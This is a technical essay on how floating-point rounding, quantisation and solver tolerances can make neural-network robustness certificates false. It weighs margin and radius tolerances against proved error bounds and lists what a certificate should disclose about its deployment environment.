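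This extrapolation assumes the machine rounds every operation to the short format, so hardware that adds in float32 should do better. But the search misses some counterexamples, and a complete verifier has no conservative margin to offset the errors. Either way, an ordinary test set could plausibly contain a few false certificates even without an attacker, which was very unlikely in float32.

### Quantised weights make a different network

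Unlike rounding during execution, quantisation changes the weights themselves by storing them in fewer bits. The new weights define a different function even in exact arithmetic. That function has its own margins and Lipschitz constants, so it needs its own certificate. The 8-bit row in the Qwen table mostly reflects the change in weights, because Wu and Xu rounded the weights to 8 bits but computed in bfloat16. Converting float32 weights to bfloat16 is also a mild form of quantisation, and changes each weight by up to 0.4%.

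Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that quantising a network can remove its robustness and that reducing the number of bits further can restore it. Their example has one input and four hidden neurons. Its weights need only one binary digit after the point, so they are exact in every version, and the versions differ only in how they truncate intermediate results. One output is 3/8 in exact arithmetic and with three digits after the point, but 1/4 with two digits and 1/2 with one. They placed the decision boundary so that an input of 3/2 is robust to changes of up to 1 with one or three digits, but not with two.

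A certificate for the most precise version therefore does not cover versions with fewer bits, and certificates for two versions do not cover the bit widths between them. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested an 890-neuron MNIST classifier quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. Reluplex, which analyses the network in real arithmetic, gave wrong verdicts about the quantised versions, more often as the number of bits fell. Some differences between the real-arithmetic and quantised networks must have been large enough to change the verdict, whereas nobody has traced an ordinary float32 failure to rounding.

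Verifying the quantised network directly avoids the mismatch, but it can be slow. Giacobbe and colleagues encoded every integer operation exactly, and their solver took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes to find an attack. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes an encoding that is orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. It also proves that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so faster tools will probably still struggle with some networks.

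Another approach is to bound the difference between the two networks. Suppose a verifier proves that the original network's worst margin in the ball is 0.5 logits, and another proof shows that quantisation lowers the margin by at most 0.2 anywhere in the ball. The quantised network then has a margin of at least 0.3, so the certificate holds for it too. *QEBVerif* (2022) computes bounds on the output error caused by quantisation over a region of inputs. Its experiments suggest a possible correlation between larger errors and lower robustness. Murray notes that several other methods for comparing a network with its quantised version assume that both run in real arithmetic. With those methods, the remaining 0.3 logits would still have to exceed any loss of margin from rounding during execution.

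### Certificates carried over to float16, bfloat16 and int8

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to carrying float32 certificates over to the formats that companies use. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If that class has a probability of at least p, the certified Euclidean radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate holds only with high confidence because p is estimated by sampling.

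To certify a converted network, Ugare and colleagues run it on some of the same noisy copies and count how often its answer differs from the original network's. They calculate an upper limit ζ on the probability of disagreement and reduce the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ). For int8, ζ averaged 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for an ImageNet network. With p = 0.9 and σ = 1, a ζ of 0.009 shortens the radius by about 4%, from 1.28 to 1.23.

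Some of that reduction comes from the small sample. Even if the two networks agreed on all 1,000 copies used for these averages, ζ would still be several thousandths at common confidence levels. The two networks may therefore actually disagree much less often.

The correction covers both execution and weight changes because it compares the answers the two networks give when run. It works for smoothing because the certificate depends on how often the network predicts a class. A deterministic certificate must hold for every input in the ball, so a low rate of disagreement on random samples isn't enough to transfer the certificate from one network to the other.

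Ugare and colleagues applied their method to float16, bfloat16 and int8, but they issued new certificates and did not look for counterexamples to the old ones. Apart from work on networks built to fail in one format, no published study appears to take float32 certificates at standard radii, run the network in bfloat16 and search for counterexamples. Murray's search around ordinary test images could be adapted to do this by changing the number format, and the estimate of about 40 refutations in 22,500 certificates would be easy to test.

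## Is a small tolerance margin an adequate fix?

For an honestly trained float32 network, a small tolerance is probably enough in practice. Rounding errors are usually 10^-7 to 10^-5 logits, so a verifier can require a margin a hundred times larger and lose almost no certificates. But the tolerance is a guess until someone proves that the errors are smaller than the tolerance, and it can be wrong by orders of magnitude when the weights, number format or input scale change.

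### Three kinds of tolerance

With a radius tolerance, the user verifies a slightly larger ball than the certificate claims, such as a radius of 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. With a margin tolerance, the verifier certifies an input only if the worst margin exceeds a small constant, such as 10^-4 logits, instead of zero. Both leave room for errors. A solver tolerance instead permits errors, because it is the amount by which a verifier's optimisation software may violate a constraint.

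A user can add a tolerance margin to almost any verifier without changing its code. Jia and Rinard point out that the user can adjust the biases of the network's last layer to lower the predicted class's logit by the tolerance, then verify the altered network as usual. This works only if the number format can store the change. Float32 numbers just below 8 are 4.8 × 10^-7 apart, so subtracting 10^-7 from a bias of 8 gives 8 again and the tolerance has no effect.

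Few current verifiers appear to use a radius or margin tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes descriptions of thirteen tools, written by their own teams, and no description mentions a tolerance on certificates. Only PyRAT's team claims floating-point soundness, and only on the CPU. Several of the tools rely on Gurobi, GLPK or HiGHS, which are solvers with their own tolerances.

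The explicit tolerances mostly concern counterexamples. GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml*, a configuration file for verifying power-grid networks with α,β-CROWN, sets an "attack tolerance" of 10^-4 in its counterexample search options. The 2026 competition also gives credit for a counterexample whose outputs miss the threshold by up to 10^-4, but that counterexample cannot refute another tool's certificate.

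| Tolerance | Example | Value | Effect on a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | Verifying 0.1 and claiming 0.09999 | 10^-5 | Adds room where the margin falls with distance |
| Margin | Allowance for verifier error in Jia and Rinard's attack | 3 × 10^-6 logits | Would add that much room |
| Counterexample search | GenBaB configuration | 10^-4 | Apparently none |
| Solver, ordinary constraints | Gurobi default | 10^-6 | Can make it false |
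| Solver, whole-number variables | Gurobi default | 10^-5 | Can make it false |

### What each kind buys

Let m(ρ) be the smallest real margin within a distance ρ of the input. Verifying the radius ε + δ shows that m(ε + δ) is positive. The certificate claims only ε, where the smallest margin is

m(ε) = m(ε + δ) + [m(ε) − m(ε + δ)]

The bracket is the extra margin, in logits, that the radius tolerance δ provides. If the worst margin falls by 10 logits per unit of distance, a δ of 10^-5 gives 10^-4 logits, ten times a large float32 error. At 100 logits per unit, the rate assumed earlier for per-pixel radii, the same δ gives 10^-3 logits.

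Enlarging the ball slightly can also provide no protection against rounding error. If the smallest margin is at a local minimum inside the ball, a slightly larger ball contains no smaller margin, so the bracket is zero. The same happens if every pixel that matters is already fully black or white in the worst image, because the permitted region can't grow in the direction that would lower the margin.

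The benefit of a radius tolerance therefore depends on the slope at the edge of the ball, which a complete verifier that answers only yes or no doesn't report. A Lipschitz certifier doesn't need that slope. At the larger radius, its check requires f(x) > L(ε + δ), so every certified input has at least Lδ of slack at the claimed radius ε, however flat the network is. With bound propagation, the benefit can be calculated from the final linear lower bound on the margin. If the radius limits the change per pixel, shrinking it by δ raises the minimum of that bound by δ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

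A margin tolerance τ has the same units as the rounding error in the margin. If a verifier correctly bounds the worst-case margin in real arithmetic and certifies only when that bound exceeds τ, the certificate can be false only if rounding lowers the running network's margin by more than τ. This holds however steeply the margin changes with the input.

Tolerances of these sizes would remove few certificates. The slack measured for the AOL network has a density of 760 images per 0.2 logits, so a margin tolerance of 10^-3 would remove about four certificates from 10,000 test images. If 1% of images have a robust radius in each interval of 0.001, as in the data from Bosman and colleagues, a radius tolerance of 10^-5 would remove about one certificate per 10,000 images.

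A solver tolerance provides no safety margin. Lowering it from 10^-6 to 10^-9 may reduce the verifier's errors, but an input whose worst margin is barely positive still passes. *CP_NUMBER_COMPARISON_TOLERANCE*, a manual page for the general-purpose solver Octeract, covers a similar setting with a default of 10^-6. It describes constraint propagation, a technique for ruling out values that no solution can take, as "numerically unsafe by nature". Raising the tolerance can rule out more values, but only by allowing more unsafe operations. None of the verifiers discussed here is known to use Octeract, but the same trade-off between speed and safety applies to any floating-point solver.

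### The case for a tolerance

Accidental failures already seem to be very rare on ordinary float32 networks, so a tolerance helps little there. It is more useful against someone who chooses the input or the radius. An attacker who knows that the verifier requires a worst margin of 10^-3 logits can still dim an image until it barely passes, but then needs a rounding error of that size, which is rare in a network that wasn't built to deceive the verifier. Jia and Rinard's final search never succeeded from a starting margin above 3.2 × 10^-4.

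A radius tolerance would probably have stopped most of the attacks at specially chosen radii as well. The wrong certificates Jin and colleagues obtained from a mixed-integer solver suggest it accepted radii too large by about 2 × 10^-6 to 6 × 10^-6. If the solver had verified 10^-5 beyond each claimed radius, it should have rejected nearly all of the wrong certificates. Murray's float32 counterexamples on unaltered networks are at radii of at most 2 × 10^-6, so subtracting 10^-5 from them would leave no ball to certify.

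Rounding is also rarely the weakest assumption in a safety argument. The exact radius is usually chosen by convention, and a bug in the verifier can shift a bound by far more than float32 rounding does. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was built over two months with an AI coding assistant, and its developers call it "vibe-coded". That isn't evidence for or against the correctness of its certificates.

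For randomised smoothing certificates, sampling error can matter more than rounding. Jin and colleagues refuted up to 21.11% of these certificates when the certifier drew 100 noisy copies of each image, but at most 4.79% when it drew 10,000. Rounding errors don't shrink as the number of copies grows, so most of the failures with 100 copies probably came from sampling. They note that they did not study how their success rate relates to the probability of failure that smoothing allows.

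### The case against

Jia and Rinard reject verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. No floating-point complete verifier guaranteed anything when they wrote, so nobody knew how large an error the extra 0.00001 had to cover. On some networks, the true safe radius could differ from the verified one by much more. They also reject a fixed threshold on the logit margin, because an adversary can scale the logits.

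Their objection to the threshold doesn't apply to a radius tolerance. Multiplying all logits by 10^7 multiplies both the rounding error and the rate at which the margin falls by 10^7, so a given δ covers the same share of the error. A radius tolerance depends on the units of the input instead of the scale of the logits. Neither a threshold nor a radius tolerance is safe against an adversary who can enlarge the rounding error alone, as Murray did with huge biases that cancel.

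A large enough tolerance does fix floating-point unsoundness for a single fixed network, so Jia and Rinard's conclusion that ad hoc patches can't fix the problem is too strong in that case. But it is difficult to find out how large the tolerance has to be.

Jin and colleagues make a similar argument about subtracting a constant γ from a computed radius R. The error in R can grow with the number of input features and the number of operations, so they call choosing γ "inherently error prone". They constructed a linear classifier for which even R − 0.1 is too large. Every weight is 3.3 × 10^-9, and the bias and every input coordinate are 3.3 × 10^9. As the number of coordinates grows from 20 to 1,000, the error in the radius reaches about 1,000.

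With 1,000 coordinates, each product is about 10.9, so the products add up to about 10,900 and the bias dominates the sum, which is about 3.3 × 10^9. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, about 1.04 × 10^-7, gives a radius R of about 3.2 × 10^16. Float64 numbers of that size are 4 apart, so subtracting the tolerance of 0.1 leaves R unchanged.

These scales are very artificial. The certified radius is about 300,000 times the length of the input because the bias almost entirely determines the class. An error of 1,000 is only 3 × 10^-14 of the radius. If we measure the inputs in units of 3.3 × 10^9 and adjust the weights to match, every coordinate becomes 1, the radius becomes 9.6 million and the error becomes about 3 × 10^-7, so subtracting 0.1 would be more than enough. For a linear classifier on real MNIST images, with a radius of 333.6, Jin and colleagues found the error in the 13th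 decimal place.

The example shows that an absolute tolerance is meaningless unless the scale of the radius is known, but it doesn't show that radius errors of 0.1 are likely. A relative tolerance of 10^-12 would easily cover the error here, since it would allow a margin of about 32,000.

But relative tolerances fail in other cases. Suppose a linear classifier's products add up to 1,000,000.001 and the bias is −1,000,000. The exact result is 0.001, but float64 numbers near a million are about 10^-10 apart, so one rounding can change the result by 6 × 10^-8 of its value. A relative tolerance of 10^-12 is far too small to cover that error. The error depends on the size of the numbers that cancel, which can't be inferred from the radius or the final margin.

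### When a tolerance becomes a proof

A margin tolerance is justified if it is at least as large as a proved bound on every error that could make the certificate false. For verifiers that bound the worst margin directly, the proof is short. Let B̂ be the lower bound that the verifier's program outputs, and suppose that someone has proved two facts:

- The real margin is at least B̂ − q throughout the ball. The number q covers rounding in the verifier and the effects of solver tolerances.
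- The running network's margin is within E of the real margin at every floating-point input in the ball, for the stated deployment environment.

For any x' in the ball, the running network's margin f(x') is then at least the real margin minus E, so

f(x') ≥ B̂ − q − E

If the verifier certifies only when B̂ > τ, and τ is at least q + E, this margin is positive, so the certificate holds for the network as it runs. The condition must hold for each competing class. For a Lipschitz certifier, τ must also cover the error at the certified input. Murray's floating-point check does this, using a separate τ for each input and competing class.

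In the two-layer example with invented weights, E was 0.0043 logits in float32. If the verifier's own bound can be wrong by at most 0.0001, a tolerance of 0.0044 is enough. This tolerance is several hundred times larger than a typical error, yet at AOL's density of slack it would remove only about 17 certificates in 10,000 images. But Murray's CIFAR-10 network lost more than half of its certificates to the corresponding allowance.

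The same tolerance would be worthless if the network ran in float16, where the bound for the invented network exceeds 45 logits.

A radius tolerance of δ covers errors in the logits only if the verifier's bound provably improves by at least q + E when the radius shrinks by δ. The Lipschitz constant or the coefficients of a linear bound can be used to prove this, but a yes-or-no answer from the verifier can't.

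A radius tolerance does suit errors in the input, however. Suppose an application receives pixel values in float64 and converts them to float32. If the values run from 0 to 1, the conversion moves each one by at most 3 × 10^-8, so enlarging a per-pixel radius by that amount covers the conversion error. For Euclidean distance on an MNIST image, the allowance is √784 times as large, or about 8 × 10^-7. The same approach works if the software that measures distances can understate them by a known amount.

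### Bounding the verifier's error

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, as in the solver JET, is the most direct way to remove the verifier's own rounding error. Jin and colleagues prove that if a radius formula is sound in real arithmetic, the lower end of the interval computed this way never overstates the radius. When they used this method for random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% under both threat models.

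Their theorem assumes the classifier's output at the certified input is exact and doesn't bound the classifier's rounding at other inputs in the ball, so it controls q but not E. Jin and colleagues also leave its use in neural network verifiers to future work. One obstacle is that interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, the rule for subtraction puts x − x between −1 and 1 instead of at 0, and such overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

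Intervals can cover the network's execution too if the verifier applies them to every operation. But, as the order detectors showed, they can miss the machine's result if the machine adds in a different order from the verifier. Slides from Continental (2026), the car-parts manufacturer, give an example with 2^53, 1 and 1 in float64. Adding the two 1s first produces an interval that misses the result of adding them to 2^53 one at a time, while the interval for the other order covers both results. The slides announce upcoming work that includes an algorithm that can handle the effects of order.

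Jia and Rinard consider both exact and conservative solvers for mixed-integer verifiers. An exact solver uses fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and they see three obstacles to using one. It would probably be too slow for the amount of arithmetic in a network. The bounds on each neuron that it takes as input would also have to be exact. Finally, the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that supports this.

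A conservative solver accepts approximate answers but turns them into safe bounds. For linear problems, one way to do this uses multipliers that the solver computes for the constraints. Suppose we want the smallest value of x + 2y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and x + y must be at least 1. The true minimum is 1, and the ideal multiplier for the constraint is also 1. If the solver returns 0.999 because of numerical error, we can still write

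x + 2y = 0.999(x + y) + 0.001x + 1.001y ≥ 0.999

The bound is valid, though slightly too low. A program can check this inequality with downward rounding, and the check doesn't depend on the solver being correct. A mixed-integer solver splits its problem into many linear ones, and each needs such a bound. Jia and Rinard consider conservative solving more feasible than exact solving. But the constraints must also allow for rounding in the network, and that allowance depends on how the network runs.

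A separate program can also check the verifier's result, but this check may itself use a tolerance. LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* describes a checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that recomputes the bounds in an α,β-CROWN certificate. It accepts the certificate only if the two sets match up to a small floating-point tolerance. A match makes a programming error less likely, but two floating-point calculations can agree closely and both be slightly too favourable, so matching bounds alone don't prove a value for q.

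### Bounding the network's error

Layer-by-layer error bounds supply E, and measurements in float64 can tighten them. This method takes the least work for the networks that Murray studied, but it depends on restrictive assumptions. The activation functions must not round, which allows ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh. The machine must round the result of every operation to the nearest floating-point number and must not replace extremely small results with zero. TensorFlow's float32 code does replace them, so Murray ran the networks in a simpler program that met the assumptions. A separate extension of the theory covers this replacement, but it has no computer-checked proof.

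A proof checker has verified the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python that users still have to trust. Murray tested its real-arithmetic core against the output of a formally verified certifier and audited the added floating-point code by hand.

It may be easier to remove the network's rounding errors than to bound them. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of a step s₀ and weights to multiples of a step s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the error in the computed sum is at most E and s₀·s₁ is more than 2E, rounding that sum to the nearest multiple of s₀·s₁ recovers the exact value.

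For example, steps of 1/16 and 1/64 give sums in multiples of 1/1024, or about 0.00098. If the error is at most 0.0004 and the machine returns 0.5002, the exact sum must be 0.5, because the next multiple is about 0.50098. The error bound can be loose, so the method is attractive for algorithms such as Winograd convolution. Ordinary dot products may not need the correction. If the absolute values of the products add up to 20, that is 20,480 units of 1/1024, far below the limit of 2^24 units under which float32 sums are exact in any order.

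The restriction changes the network, so the verifier has to analyse the restricted version, including the step that rounds each layer's activations back to multiples of s₀. The developer may also have to retrain the network to recover accuracy. Jia and Rinard note that there had been much less research on training and verifying robust quantised networks than real-valued ones. Fixed-point execution is therefore a good choice for someone who designs the whole system, but it doesn't help a user who has to certify an existing float32 model.

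Verifying the program that runs the network would in principle cover every rounding error. Manino and colleagues found that current C verifiers can't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also cite earlier work in which such tools failed to prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms are equivalent once the inputs exceeded 10 × 10 × 10. For now, program verification is an option for individual components but not for whole classifiers.

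### What a certificate should disclose

If nobody has proved that the tolerance covers the errors, the certificate should describe a real-arithmetic guarantee plus an engineering allowance. It should not describe the result as a guarantee about the deployed network. A reader also needs enough detail to judge whether the allowance is plausible:

- **The tolerance and its scale.** The certificate should give the type and value of the tolerance, the range of the inputs and the typical size of the margins. A margin tolerance of 10^-4 is generous if margins are around 5 logits and meaningless if they are around 10^-6.
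- **The solver settings.** These should be the values that the solver used during the run, because the defaults can be hard to see. MathWorks notes that its interface to α,β-CROWN applies default values at runtime that are not visible when the user creates the options, and that depend on the chosen algorithm.
- **The deployment environment.** This means the number format, hardware, library versions, batch size and convolution algorithm. The 2026 competition, for instance, replays every counterexample on a CPU with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0.
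- **The evidence for the tolerance.** The certificate should give the largest difference between the deployed format and float64, the number of inputs tested, and the number of certificates that passed by less than, say, ten times the tolerance.
- **The origin of the weights.** Measurements on ordinary images are reasonable evidence for a network that the user trained, but weak evidence for one from an untrusted supplier.

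It should also list the changes that would invalidate the allowance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include such a list with their proved float32 certificates, and the same format would suit unproved ones. Besides the convolution algorithms and matrix units mentioned earlier, they rule out automatic conversion to float16 or bfloat16 and compiler options that reorder sums into lower precision. One of their networks, which computes distances in a maze, is exact in float32 for up to 1.39 million steps but gives wrong answers in float16 from step 684.

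Suppose a solver with a feasibility tolerance of 10^-9 finds that an MNIST classifier's real-arithmetic margin stays above 10^-3 logits for 9,400 test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. Suppose also that the float32 and float64 margins differ by at most 4 × 10^-6 on all 10,000 images on a particular graphics card. An honest statement might include both results, the solver's tolerance and the name of the card, and add that no one has proved a bound on the float32–float64 difference for the other inputs in each ball.
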